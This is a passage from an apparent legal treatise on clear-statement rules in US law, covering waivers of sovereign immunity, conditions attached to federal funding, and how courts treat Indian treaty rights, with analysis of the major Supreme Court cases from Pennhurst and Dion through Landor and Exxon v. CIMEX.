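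These cases support Nagle's main complaint. He argues that Congress can easily write a general waiver but will struggle to specify its scope, because it would have to anticipate each remedy and type of claim.

### How Congress responded

Congress reversed several of these rulings. In response to *Atascadero*, it stated explicitly that "A State shall not be immune under the Eleventh Amendment". The conference report said that the Court had misinterpreted what Congress wanted in 1973. The new law covered only violations after October 1986, so it did not help Muth, whose claim concerned the 1983–84 school year. It did not help Lane either. He relied on a clause that provided the same remedies against states as against "any public or private entity", but O'Connor found two other conceivable readings of it. She conceded that neither was entirely satisfactory, but their existence was enough to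 defeat his claim.

Congress took longer to rewrite the bankruptcy provision. Under the U.S. Code's current *Waiver of sovereign immunity* section, immunity "is abrogated as to a governmental unit" for a long list of Code provisions.

Congress responded fastest to *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), in which the Court held that Ohio could not collect civil penalties from the federal government for pollution at a uranium plant. Ohio had relied on two statutes, and Congress amended only the one on hazardous waste.

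| Ruling | Congress's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| *Atascadero*, June 1985 | Removed the states' immunity expressly, October 1986 | About 16 months |
| *Dellmuth*, June 1989 | Did the same in the education statute, October 1990 | About 16 months |
| *Nordic Village*, February 1992 | Rewrote the bankruptcy provision, October 1994 | About 32 months |
| *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, April 1992 | Amended the hazardous-waste statute but not the Clean Water Act, October 1992 | Under 6 months |
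| *Lane*, June 1996 | No override | |
| *Sossamon*, April 2011 | No override | |
| *Cooper*, March 2012 | No override | |

The early overrides suggest that the rule was defeating what Congress wanted, although a later Congress's actions are imperfect evidence of what an earlier one intended. Congress's silence since 1996 is harder to interpret. It may be content with the later rulings, or it may find legislating more difficult than it did. Who lost may matter too, since prisoners and dismissed cadets have less influence in Washington than bankruptcy lawyers or state environmental agencies. The practical result of *Lane v. Pena*, according to a summary by the disability-rights legal group DREDF, is that the federal government does not pay damages under section 504.

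### What now suffices

The Supreme Court applied the rewritten bankruptcy provision to tribes in *Lac du Flambeau Band v. Coughlin* (2023). A lender owned by a Wisconsin tribe kept trying to collect an $1,100 payday loan from Brian Coughlin after he filed for bankruptcy, which normally halts debt collection. The Bankruptcy Code abrogates the immunity of every "governmental unit" and defines that term with a long list that does not mention tribes but ends with "other foreign or domestic government". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the majority, concluded that this phrase covered every government. Congress did not have to name tribes, because it need not use "magic words" to abrogate immunity.

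Justice Neil Gorsuch, the only dissenter, thought a tribe was neither a foreign nor a domestic government. American law has long treated tribes as something in between, and Congress usually names them when it means to include them. He also noted that the Court had never before found an abrogation of tribal immunity in a statute that did not mention tribes. His reading is rather strained as ordinary English, since a tribe in Wisconsin is a government inside the country, but it seems no less plausible than the readings that preserved the federal government's immunity in *Nordic Village* and *Lane*.

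A year later Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court in *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024). Reginald Kirtz said that a federal lender had reported him as behind on a loan he had already repaid. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers sue "any person" who breaks certain duties, and it defines "person" to include a government agency. The Act has no separate waiver of immunity for such suits, but the Court held that none was needed, because Congress would have had no reason to create a claim against agencies and leave them immune from it. For the same reason, the amendment imagined for the Clean Lakes Act could work without mentioning immunity.

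*United States v. Miller* (2025) limited the effect of an express waiver. The facts were nearly the same as in *Nordic Village*. Two shareholders had used $145,000 of a Utah company's money to pay their own federal taxes, and the bankruptcy trustee tried to recover it. Congress had expressly waived immunity for the Code section he used, but that section lets a trustee undo a payment only if an actual creditor could have undone it under other law, here Utah's. No creditor could have, because the United States is immune from such a claim outside bankruptcy.

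The trustee argued that the waiver removed this obstacle as well. Jackson, writing for eight justices, held that a waiver lets a court hear a claim but does not change what the claimant has to prove. Gorsuch dissented again. In his view, Utah law had recognised the claim all along, immunity was a defence to it, and Congress had taken that defence away. The trustee in *Nordic Village* would probably win today, because he relied on sections of the Code that did not depend on what a creditor could do under state law.

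### Exxon's refinery

The Court went further in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* (2026). In 1960 Cuba's new communist government confiscated Exxon's refinery and more than a hundred service stations, which two state-owned companies now run. In 1996, after Cuba shot down two unarmed American planes, Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which lets Americans sue "any person" that "traffics in" property confiscated from them. The Act also let presidents suspend these suits, and they did so until May 2019. Exxon sued the day the suspension ended. An American commission had valued Exxon's loss at over $70 million in 1969. With interest and triple damages, the claim now exceeds $1 billion.

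The Act does not mention immunity from suit. The Cuban companies argued that Exxon therefore had to fit its case within one of the exceptions in the 1976 immunity statute, and two lower courts agreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, reversed. He accepted that Congress must make an abrogation "unmistakably clear", but equated this with being "clearly discernible from the sum total" of Congress's work, a phrase from *Kirtz*. He found that four features of the Act together met this standard.

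The definition of "person" mattered most, because it includes "any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state". Kavanaugh thought this matched *Kirtz*, and noted that very few federal statutes create claims expressly against foreign state bodies.

He then reasoned that plaintiffs could almost never satisfy the 1976 exceptions if they applied. The relevant ones require commercial activity or direct effects in the United States, and the Helms-Burton Act also wrote the trade embargo on Cuba into law. Applying the exceptions would therefore make the Act defeat its own purpose, and Congress does not ordinarily pass laws that do so.

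Third, the Act cross-references the general statute on federal-law claims and treats these cases like "any other action" under it, whereas suits under the 1976 Act rest on a separate jurisdictional provision. Finally, the President's power to suspend suits resembled the system before 1976, when the executive branch in effect decided which foreign governments were immune. Kavanaugh found it implausible that Congress had revived that system and also kept the 1976 exceptions.

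The defendants also pointed out that Congress had dropped an express amendment to the immunity statute from an early draft of the bill. Kavanaugh replied that the draft had covered foreign governments themselves as well as their companies. He added that counting the removal against Exxon would be another demand for magic words.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, agreed that Congress needs no set formula, but she argued that creating a right to sue is separate from removing immunity, and that the Act did only the first. On her reading, *Kirtz* depended on the fact that the claim against federal agencies would have been useless without a waiver. Foreign state companies differ because the 1976 immunity statute already lets plaintiffs sue them in some circumstances. The trial court had found that Exxon's claim against CIMEX met one of that statute's exceptions, though the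 appeals court wanted more evidence. Kagan added that the Act was aimed mainly at private investors who might profit from seized property, so it would still have substantial effect even if most Cuban state companies stayed immune. She also noted that in the same Act, Congress amended the immunity statute's rules on seizing property to satisfy a judgment but left its rules on immunity from suit unchanged.

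### Did the Court loosen the standard?

Brett and Evans (2026) argue in *Exxon v. CIMEX and the Erosion of Foreign Sovereign Immunity* that the Court let Congress strip a foreign sovereign of immunity by implication. They expect plaintiffs who sue foreign state companies under antitrust or racketeering statutes to argue that those statutes remove immunity too, and they warn that other countries may treat the United States the same way in their own courts.

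The prediction about other statutes seems exaggerated. Kavanaugh distinguished the handful of laws that name foreign state bodies as defendants from those that create a general right to sue, which he left under the 1976 exceptions. The Helms-Burton Act was also more explicit about who could be sued than the statutes in *Atascadero* and *Dellmuth*, and Scalia's 1989 sentence allows for a text like that.

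The criticism of the standard itself is much stronger. In *Nordic Village* one plausible alternative reading was enough to preserve immunity, and Kagan's reading, which two courts had already adopted, was surely plausible. Kavanaugh reached certainty by combining inferences from the embargo, a cross-reference and a presidential power, which is close to the reasoning from structure that Kennedy dismissed in *Dellmuth*. The majority claimed to be applying the usual rule, so people suing American agencies can cite the decision too. It could have defended a more lenient test for foreign governments, whose immunity now comes from an ordinary statute that any later Congress may override, but it did not. Kagan would instead have been especially strict about foreign immunity, because the 1976 Act was meant to deal with the subject comprehensively.

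Exxon may still never collect anything, since the majority assumed that the separate protection for foreign state property could remain in place. The Court also declined to say whether the Act removes the immunity of other countries' state companies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* says the answer will show how much weight the definition of "person" carried. The definition covers the agencies of any foreign state, so if it was unmistakably clear on its own, a Spanish or Chinese state company that traffics in confiscated property has lost its immunity too. Kagan took the majority's refusal to say so as a sign that it did not fully trust its own argument.

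## Federal funding conditions: notice and consent

States also take on legal duties when they accept federal money, because Congress usually attaches conditions to it. The Constitution's Spending Clause lets Congress tax and spend for the "general Welfare", and courts have long allowed such conditions. Under the clear-statement rule, a condition binds a recipient only if Congress stated it clearly enough for the recipient to accept it knowingly.

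In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld some highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. Conditions like this let Congress influence matters it might have no power to regulate directly. The usual justification is that a state can turn the money down. The Court therefore compares a funding statute to a contract, in which Congress makes an offer and the state accepts by taking the money. As with a contract, a coerced acceptance is not valid, and courts interpret unclear terms against the party that drafted them.

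### The hospital at Pennhurst

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Pennhurst was a Pennsylvania institution for about 1,200 people with intellectual disabilities. Terri Lee Halderman, a resident, sued in 1974. The trial court found that staff often physically abused or drugged residents, and that some residents had lost skills while living there.

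An appeals court ruled for the residents under a 1975 Act that gave states money for programmes for people with developmental disabilities. The residents had not relied on the Act until the court suggested it. One section of the Act listed congressional "findings", including that such people "have a right to appropriate treatment" and should receive it in the setting that least restricted their liberty. The court read these findings as a duty that Pennsylvania had to meet at its own expense.

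Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, disagreed. Other sections of the Act described what a state had to do "as a condition" of receiving money, but this one did not. He concluded that Congress had only expressed a preference for certain kinds of treatment. If Congress wants to impose a condition on a grant, he wrote, "it must do so unambiguously", since a state cannot knowingly accept terms that it is unaware of or can't work out. He added that this rule applied with most force when the potential obligations were open-ended. Pennsylvania had received about $1.6 million under the Act in 1976, and nobody could say how much "appropriate treatment" for every resident would cost.

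Rehnquist asked whether Congress had spoken clearly enough for Pennsylvania to make an informed choice, not whether the state would have accepted such a bargain. He consulted committee reports and senators' speeches, which he thought supported his reading, so *Pennhurst* was less strict about evidence than *Dellmuth* was eight years later.

*Pennhurst* also required clarity for a different reason: to tell the recipient what it was agreeing to, rather than to assure judges that Congress had faced the issue, as in *Bass*, the case about the felon's guns. This notice rationale does not depend on a state's special dignity, so it also protects a private clinic or university that takes federal money.

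### Knowing the price of a broken promise

*Pennhurst* concerned whether a duty existed. In *Barnes v. Gorman* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the penalty for breaking a duty that was already clear.

Kansas City police arrested Jeffrey Gorman, who was paraplegic, after a fight with a nightclub bouncer. The police van could not take his wheelchair, so officers strapped him to a narrow bench with a seatbelt and his own belt. He fell during the ride, injured his back and shoulder, and could no longer work full time. A jury found that the police had discriminated against him because of his disability and awarded him over $1 million in compensatory damages and $1.2 million in punitive damages.

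Gorman had sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and a similar provision of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Both provisions use the remedies of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes but mentions no remedy for victims. Earlier decisions had inferred a right to sue and to recover compensation. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, held that a remedy was available only if the recipient had notice that taking federal money exposed it to that kind of liability. He reasoned that when a statute does not specify remedies, recipients can expect those that courts traditionally give for breach of contract, which include compensation and court orders but generally not punitive damages.

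A recipient of federal funds has to weigh the possible cost of a breach, even when it knows what it has promised. The obvious objection to extending the rule in this way is that a police force that promises not to discriminate can avoid any penalty by keeping its word. But a large employer cannot guarantee that every employee will do so. Scalia pointed out that compensation alone might exceed what a recipient gets from the government, and he doubted that recipients would have taken the money if they had also been exposed to punitive damages of unpredictable size.

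Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result on the narrower ground that city governments were already immune from punitive damages. He thought contract law had little to do with the way the police had treated Gorman, and noted that *Pennhurst* concerned a state's duty to pay for services. Justice David Souter accepted the comparison to contract law for punitive damages but warned that it might give less clear answers about how to measure compensation.

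In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), parents who had won a dispute over their son's special education wanted the school district to pay for their expert consultant. The statute let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". A conference report had said that this phrase included experts' fees, but the Court refused to award them. It asked whether a state official deciding whether to accept federal funds would clearly understand that the state might have to pay such fees. This test follows from the notice rationale, since a state accepts the terms Congress enacted, not the unstated wishes of legislators. It is less obvious why an official could not learn of this possible liability from a published report.

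### Damages for humiliation

Souter's warning proved apt in the Supreme Court case *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller, P.L.L.C.* (2022). Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, asked a small physical therapy business in the Dallas–Fort Worth area to provide a sign language interpreter. It refused and told her she could use written notes, lip reading or gestures. She found treatment elsewhere and sued under section 504 and the Affordable Care Act. Both laws applied because the business took Medicare and Medicaid payments. The trial court found that the only injuries for which she could claim compensation were humiliation, frustration and emotional distress.

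In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the plaintiff could not recover damages for emotional distress. Under *Barnes*, a funding recipient is liable only for remedies it had notice of, and where the statute is silent, it can expect only the usual contract remedies. Because contract law generally does not compensate emotional distress, Roberts concluded that the business had not agreed to pay for it.

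Cummings replied that contract law has an exception for breaches that are especially likely to cause serious emotional disturbance, as discrimination is. The exception appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Roberts answered that the same work allows punitive damages for breaches that are also certain civil wrongs, and that *Barnes* had not applied that exception. He reasoned that recipients could be expected to know the basic rules of contract law but not every special one. He added that the states disagreed about the emotional disturbance exception. New York, for instance, had denied emotional distress damages to parents whose newborn was abducted from a hospital.

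Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, accepted that recipients needed notice but thought Roberts had compared the statutes with the wrong contracts. Most contracts are about money, so financial loss is usually the only loss that matters. But courts have long compensated distress when someone breaks a different kind of promise, such as one to marry, to look after a body before burial or to deliver a sensitive telegram. Breyer thought a promise not to discriminate was more like these than like a promise to deliver timber. He also distinguished damages for distress, which compensate the victim for a real loss, from punitive damages.

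Breyer has the better argument if the test is what a recipient would expect. A clinic does not need to study contract law to realise that a disabled patient it turns away may feel humiliated and ask for compensation. Roberts's general rule is easier for courts to apply, but it leaves many victims of discrimination with no damages. As Breyer noted, a separate statute expressly lets employees recover for distress, while students and patients now cannot recover for it under these funding statutes.

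Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with Roberts's result but called the contract comparison imperfect. He would have relied on the principle that Congress, not the courts, should expand remedies. That principle supports the outcome more directly, because courts had inferred even the right to sue under Title VI.

In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the demand for clarity to the right to sue. South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid programme. Federal law requires states to let Medicaid patients choose any qualified provider, but the Court held that the law did not clearly enough give patients a right to enforce that requirement in court. The Court described cutting off funds as the typical remedy when a state breaks a condition. It also suggested that treaties might be another useful comparison,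 because they too depend on consent.

### A shaved head

In each of these cases, Congress could have changed the result for future cases by writing a clearer statute. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), the Supreme Court introduced an obstacle that clearer drafting cannot remove.

Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, had kept a religious vow not to cut his hair for about 20 years, and it reached his knees. In 2020 he served a short prison sentence in Louisiana, where the first two facilities respected his vow. With three weeks left to serve, he was moved to a third, and he brought a copy of a federal appeals court ruling that Louisiana prisons had to let Rastafarians keep their hair. According to Landor, a guard threw the copy in the trash. The warden told Landor to provide proof of his beliefs from his sentencing judge. When he could not produce it at once,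 guards handcuffed him to a chair and shaved his head.

Landor sued under the same religious-freedom statute as the Texas inmate in *Sossamon*. He had been released, so a court order protecting him in prison could no longer help him, and immunity barred damages from the state. He could therefore seek damages only from the officers themselves. The statute counts officials and others acting under state law as part of the "government" that prisoners can sue, and in *Tanzin* the same wording had been enough to allow damages against federal officials.

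Gorsuch, writing for six justices, held on constitutional grounds that individuals cannot be personally liable under a Spending Clause statute unless they have voluntarily and knowingly consented to such suits. He did not decide whether the statute's words allowed damages here. He reasoned that the power to spend does not include a power to regulate conduct. Congress can stop paying a recipient that breaks its terms, but any further penalty requires the agreement of whoever has to bear it. Louisiana's prison system had agreed to some suits by taking federal money, but the officers had made no agreement with the federal government.

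Landor argued, among other things, that the officers were the prison system's agents and had to follow its instructions. Gorsuch replied that agents do not become liable to the other side when their principal breaks a contract. If a building firm fails to finish a house, for example, its employee does not owe the customer damages. It also did not matter that the officers might have known about the statute, because knowing about other people's contract does not make someone a party to it.

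Landor also pointed out that individual consent is not among the requirements *Dole* lists for funding conditions. Gorsuch answered that *Dole* forbids coercion and requires unambiguous terms, and that both rules exist to make consent genuine. He also rejected the argument that the officers had accepted federal money through their wages. On that theory, he wrote, Congress could regulate anyone who received a penny of federal money, including university coaches and doctors.

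Landor's last argument relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out its other powers. In *Sabri v. United States* (2004), the Court had upheld a law against bribing officials of federally funded bodies, even though it applied to people who had never taken federal money. Gorsuch distinguished that law because it protected federal funds from corruption. He reasoned that suits against prison officers might protect religious freedom, but they did not protect the funds from theft or graft.

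### Jackson's dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the statute plainly allowed damages and that Congress had the power to provide them. She accepted that a funding statute takes effect only when someone takes the money. But she argued that once a state has accepted, the statute is federal law, and that Congress has the power "to legislate, not merely to negotiate". Before this case, she wrote, the Court had used the contract comparison to require clear notice and to fill gaps in unclear statutes. In her view, the majority had turned this aid to interpretation into a limit on Congress's power.

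Jackson pointed out that Congress had used highway money in *Dole* to restrict what teenagers could do, even though the teenagers had not agreed to the conditions. Gorsuch replied that the states had restricted the teenagers, using their own powers, after accepting Congress's terms. Jackson thought this made no practical difference, because in both cases a state took federal money and individuals became subject to new rules. She also listed existing laws that penalise people who work for recipients of federal funds, including nursing-home employees who falsify assessments of residents and hospital doctors who negligently break rules on emergency care.

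Her strongest point concerns *Sabri*. If Congress can punish outsiders to protect its money from theft, it is hard to see why it cannot make prison officers pay damages to ensure that the money buys the treatment of prisoners that the state promised. Gorsuch answered that this principle would let Congress regulate almost anything by spending a little money on something related. That worry is serious for coaches and doctors in general, but less so for state officers carrying out the programme Congress paid for.

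### Why clearer words would not help

*Landor* goes beyond a clear-statement rule because it limits what Congress can do with the spending power, however plainly Congress writes. An unambiguous sentence about emotional distress would have given Jane Cummings her damages. But amending the statute in *Landor* to read "a state prison officer who violates this Act shall personally pay damages to the prisoner" would not help a future prisoner in Landor's position unless the officers had agreed to it.

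Gorsuch identified two ways Congress could make officers liable. As a condition of funding, it could require a state either to have its officers sign separate agreements with the federal government consenting to these suits or to pass a law making them liable. Louisiana could also pass such a law on its own, and the officers' lawyer suggested that Landor might already have a claim under state law.

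The Congressional Research Service's *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026) adds that Congress could instead seek a clear waiver of the state's own immunity. Prisoners could then recover from the state, which receives the federal funds and so can consent for itself.

Jackson asked what difference a signature would make when officers already know that they must obey federal law. It would probably make very little difference to the officer who signs, but the requirement could matter a great deal to Congress and the states. In *The Conditions of Federal Funding After Landor*, McConnell warns that collecting consent from large numbers of employees may be impractical, that divided state legislatures may struggle to pass new laws, and that some states may prefer to give up the money.

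## Indian law: treaty rights and the canons that protect them

Unlike Louisiana's prison officers, who escaped liability because they had never made an agreement with the federal government, Indian tribes made hundreds of agreements with it, mostly treaties in which they gave up land in return for promises. Congress can still break those promises by ordinary statute, but courts require clear evidence that it meant to.

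### The power to break a treaty

The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 set aside a reservation in what is now Oklahoma for the Kiowa and Comanche. The Apache joined them under a separate treaty. No later treaty could give up any of the shared land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to sell about two million acres for settlement. The government's local agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, so 456 was enough. The Interior Department later counted at least 639, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had told them the price was $2.50 an acre, when it was about $1.

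Congress had these complaints before it when it approved a revised version in 1900. The new version gave the tribes extra grazing land and was part of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa, sued to stop the sale. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), Justice Edward White held for the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress could override Indian treaties, just as it could override treaties with foreign nations. He accepted that Congress had a "moral obligation" to keep its word, but held that courts had to presume it had acted in good faith and that a tribe that felt wronged would have to ask Congress for a remedy. The Supreme Court Historical Society's short account of the case, *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), reports that Kiowa landholdings fell by over 90 per cent between 1887 and 1934.

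Tribes can now sue for compensation when the government takes property that a treaty secured to them, but they still can't prevent Congress from taking it. Requiring clear evidence would not have saved the Kiowa land, because Congress knew about the treaty and the protests and went ahead. The requirement helps a tribe only when Congress has been careless, vague or silent.

### Two rules that judges run together

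Courts use what scholars call the Indian ambiguity canon as a tie-breaker, resolving doubts in the Indians' favour when a statute benefits or regulates them. The treaty-abrogation rule is closer to a clear-statement rule, because courts refuse to find that Congress has ended a treaty right without clear evidence that it chose to.

The Supreme Court's *Montana v. Blackfeet Tribe of Indians* (1985) shows how easily a tie-breaker and a stricter rule can blend together. The Blackfeet had leased land for oil and gas under a 1938 Act, and Montana taxed their royalties. The 1938 Act did not mention state taxes, but a 1924 Act had allowed them, and the 1938 Act repealed only earlier laws inconsistent with it. Montana argued that the 1924 permission had survived and covered the new leases, relying on the ordinary presumption that Congress does not repeal laws by implication.

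Justice Lewis Powell replied that "standard principles of statutory construction do not have their usual force" in Indian law. He applied the ambiguity canon and a separate rule that states may tax Indians only if Congress has clearly consented. Montana lost under both rules and probably would have lost without them, since the 1924 permission covered only "such lands" as tribes had leased under an older law. Three dissenters thought the permission was explicit enough.

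The difference matters when a court finds no ambiguity. In *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009), the Interior Department wanted to take land into trust for the Narragansett tribe under a 1934 Act covering members of any recognised tribe "now under Federal jurisdiction". The department had long read "now" to mean the time it took the land. The Supreme Court held that the word unambiguously meant 1934, so it did not apply the ambiguity canon. *Textualism and the Indian Canons of Statutory Construction*, an article in a Michigan law journal, counts at least 26 Supreme Court cases over 35 years that depended on interpreting an Indian treaty or statute. Only four discussed the ambiguity canon, and only one relied on it. The article finds that the Court has followed the treaty rules much more faithfully.

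### Hunting rights after the reservation had gone

In 1854 the Menominee received a Wisconsin reservation "to be held as Indian lands are held". The treaty did not mention hunting or fishing, but everyone later agreed that this phrase included the right to do both, since the tribe had chosen the land for its game. In the Termination Act of 1954, Congress decided to end federal supervision of the tribe and provided that state laws would apply to the Menominee "in the same manner as they apply to other citizens". After the Act took full effect in 1961, Wisconsin began prosecuting tribal members under its hunting and fishing regulations.

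The tribe sued the United States for the value of the rights it said it had lost. The Court of Claims rejected the suit because it found that the tribe still had them. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the tribe and the federal government both wanted that ruling upheld. Only Wisconsin, which was not a party, argued that the rights had ended.

In *Menominee Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to read the Termination Act as a "backhanded way" of ending the tribe's treaty rights to hunt and fish. Justice William Douglas, writing for six justices, relied heavily on a second statute that the same committees had handled. That statute gave Wisconsin criminal jurisdiction over Indian land but preserved treaty rights to hunt and fish, and Congress had extended it to the Menominee two months after passing the Termination Act. Douglas also found it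 hard to believe that Congress would have exposed the government to a compensation claim without saying so.

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with Justice Hugo Black, thought the Termination Act was "plain on its face." It applied state law and made no exception for hunting. He thought the second statute did not apply because it covered only Indian land and the reservation no longer existed. Congress had also declined to pass two bills that would have expressly preserved the rights, and the tribe's lawyer had warned Congress that the bill it chose would abolish them.

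Stewart had the better reading of the Termination Act. If the case had involved only two ordinary statutes, his argument would probably have won. Douglas's answer depends on requiring Congress to speak more clearly when a treaty is at stake, though he did not explain how much more clearly.

### Dion's eagles

In *United States v. Dion* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court supplied the missing test. Dwight Dion, a member of the Yankton Sioux, shot four bald eagles on his reservation in South Dakota, where an 1858 treaty had left the tribe free to hunt. Prosecutors charged him under the Endangered Species Act, and under the Eagle Protection Act for allegedly shooting a golden eagle.

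Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, acknowledged that earlier cases had used different standards, some requiring an express declaration from Congress and others also considering a statute's history and circumstances. He preferred explicit words because they make legislators accountable for breaking a treaty, but he did not require them. A court needed "clear evidence that Congress actually considered the conflict" between its plan and the treaty, and chose to resolve it by ending the treaty right. Marshall had required much the same assurance in *Bass*, the case about a felon's possession of guns.

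There was strong evidence that Congress meant the Eagle Protection Act to override Dion's treaty right to hunt eagles. The Act let the Secretary of the Interior issue permits to take eagles "for the religious purposes of Indian tribes". Indians would need such a permit only if the Act otherwise barred them from hunting eagles. Congress added this provision in 1962, after the Interior Department pointed out that golden eagles were important to tribal ceremonies. A House committee had listed the demand for ceremonial feathers among the threats to the species.

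Dion suggested that the permits might be for outsiders who hunted eagles on behalf of tribes. Marshall called this view "patronizing and strained" because it assumed that Indians could not catch enough eagles for themselves. Dion also produced a 1962 government memorandum stating that the Act did not apply on reservations, but there was no evidence that Congress had seen it.

The Endangered Species Act contained almost nothing about Indian hunting. Marshall did not decide whether it could have ended the treaty right by itself, because the Eagle Protection Act had already ended Dion's right to shoot bald eagles and left him no treaty defence.

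*Dion* allowed courts to use committee reports to show that Congress had ended a treaty right. Three years later, in *Dellmuth*, the Court refused to use such material to decide whether Congress had removed a state's immunity from suit. Proving that Congress ended a tribe's treaty right is therefore easier than proving that it removed a state's immunity. The permit provision alone might have defeated Dion's treaty defense, but only by inference, which would not have satisfied *Dellmuth* either.

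Under the test, *Menominee* also looks like a closer case than Douglas suggested. The tribe's lawyer had warned Congress directly about the conflict. But Congress left the subject out of the Act, and ignoring the warning does not show that Congress clearly decided to do what the lawyer had described.

In *South Dakota v. Bourland* (1993), the Court applied the test loosely. The government had taken part of a Sioux reservation for a dam and opened the land to the public. Justice Clarence Thomas held that these actions ended the tribe's treaty right to control hunting by outsiders on that land. The dissenters objected that he could not point to "a scrap of evidence" that Congress had considered this effect.

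### Silence when a state joins the Union

Tribes won the later cases in which states argued that statehood had ended tribal hunting rights. In an 1837 treaty, several Chippewa bands sold land but kept the right to hunt, fish and gather on it. Minnesota argued that any of three later events had ended that right, but the Supreme Court rejected all three arguments, 5–4, in *Minnesota v. Mille Lacs Band of Chippewa Indians* (1999).

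In 1850, President Zachary Taylor ordered the Chippewa to leave the land and stop hunting there. The Court held that he had no authority to remove them, and that the hunting ban was invalid along with the rest of the order.

The state had a stronger argument from an 1855 treaty, in which the Mille Lacs Band gave up "any and all right, title, and interest, of whatsoever nature" in other lands. This language is very broad, but the treaty never mentioned hunting, and neither did the record of the negotiations. A chief named Flat Mouth had summed up the government's aim by saying "You want land." A few months later, the same federal negotiator wrote a treaty with another Chippewa group that expressly ended its fishing rights, so he knew how to write such a term. The Court treated the broad sentence as ambiguous and read it in the band's favour.

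Minnesota's last argument was that its admission to the Union in 1858 had ended the treaty rights. The Court applied the *Dion* test to the statehood act and found no clear evidence that Congress had considered the treaty.

*Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019) raised the same issue. In 1868 the United States promised the Crow that they could hunt on its "unoccupied lands" for as long as there was game and peace. Wyoming later charged Clayvin Herrera, a Crow tribal member, with hunting out of season in a national forest. Route Fifty's *Can Congress Void a Tribal Treaty Without Telling Anyone?* (2019), written while the case was pending, bluntly stated the principle that no promise to Indians binds the United States, but Congress has to say when it is breaking one.

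The Court ruled for Herrera, again by five to four. According to Justia's *Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019), a court must ask whether Congress clearly ended the right or whether a condition the treaty set for ending it has been met. Wyoming's statehood act did not mention the treaty. In a passage quoted in Agoyo (2019), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the treaty listed the circumstances in which the right would expire, and that "Statehood is not one of them."

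### Reservation boundaries

Congress can also shrink or abolish a reservation. Most disputes arise from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when Congress divided many reservations into individual plots, called allotments, and often sold the remaining land to settlers. In *Solem v. Bartlett* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Congress must "clearly" show that it intended to change the boundaries. But the Court let judges look for that intention in what people expected at the time, later events, and even who had moved onto the land. Such evidence may show that settlers treated a reservation as if it no longer existed without showing that Congress had ended it.

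*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) narrowed this approach. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a citizen of the Seminole Nation, of serious crimes committed on land that nineteenth-century treaties had reserved for the Creek Nation. If the reservation still existed, only the federal government could prosecute him. Congress had allotted the land and weakened the Creek government. Oklahoma had treated the area, which includes most of Tulsa, as its own for over a century.

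Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five justices, held that the reservation survived because no statute had ended it. He wrote that materials outside the text could help "clear up" an ambiguity but not create one. The dissenters complained that he had declined to examine the historical evidence that precedent required. They were right that *Solem* had invited such evidence, but Gorsuch's approach better fits the demand for clarity, because the later conduct of settlers and state officials is not a clear statement by Congress.

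*Textualism and the Indian Canons* argues that courts should always have treated boundary cases as treaty-abrogation cases, and that *McGirt* in effect does so. If so, the Court has also made the test stricter than in *Dion*, where Justice Marshall allowed legislative history as proof of abrogation.

### A right the treaty did not contain

The abrogation rule protects only rights a tribe already has. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo argued that the 1868 treaty establishing their reservation required the federal government to assess their water needs and plan how to meet them. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. Turtle Talk's *Teachers Memorandum* (2023) summarises the case as holding that the United States has no obligation to provide water to the tribe.

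The *Dion* test did not apply because no one claimed that Congress had taken a right away. The justices disagreed about what the government had promised. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found no words in the treaty that imposed a duty to secure water. Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that the Navajo would have understood a promise of a permanent home in a dry region to include help in establishing what water was theirs. Both sides accepted that a reservation can carry unstated water rights. But the majority required much clearer language before it would make the government act to secure them, so the demand for clarity worked against the tribe here.

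### Why courts protect treaty rights

Judges often point to the unequal bargaining behind the treaties. In a 2019 case about a treaty with the Yakama, Gorsuch noted that federal negotiators had used a trade jargon that was not the tribe's main language, then written the treaty in English, which the Yakama could not read. As in the funding cases, courts read unclear terms against the drafter. Collins (2013) finds strong support for the treaty canon in contract law. The argument is weaker for later statutes, since a tribe is not a party to an Act of Congress.

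Powell's opinion in *Blackfeet* relied instead on the trust relationship, the federal government's special duty to look after tribes' interests. On this view, a court should assume that Congress was trying to help tribes. But the Court in *Lone Wolf* used the same supposed dependence of tribes on the government to justify letting Congress dispose of Kiowa land. The Termination Act also suggests that Congress did not always want to help.

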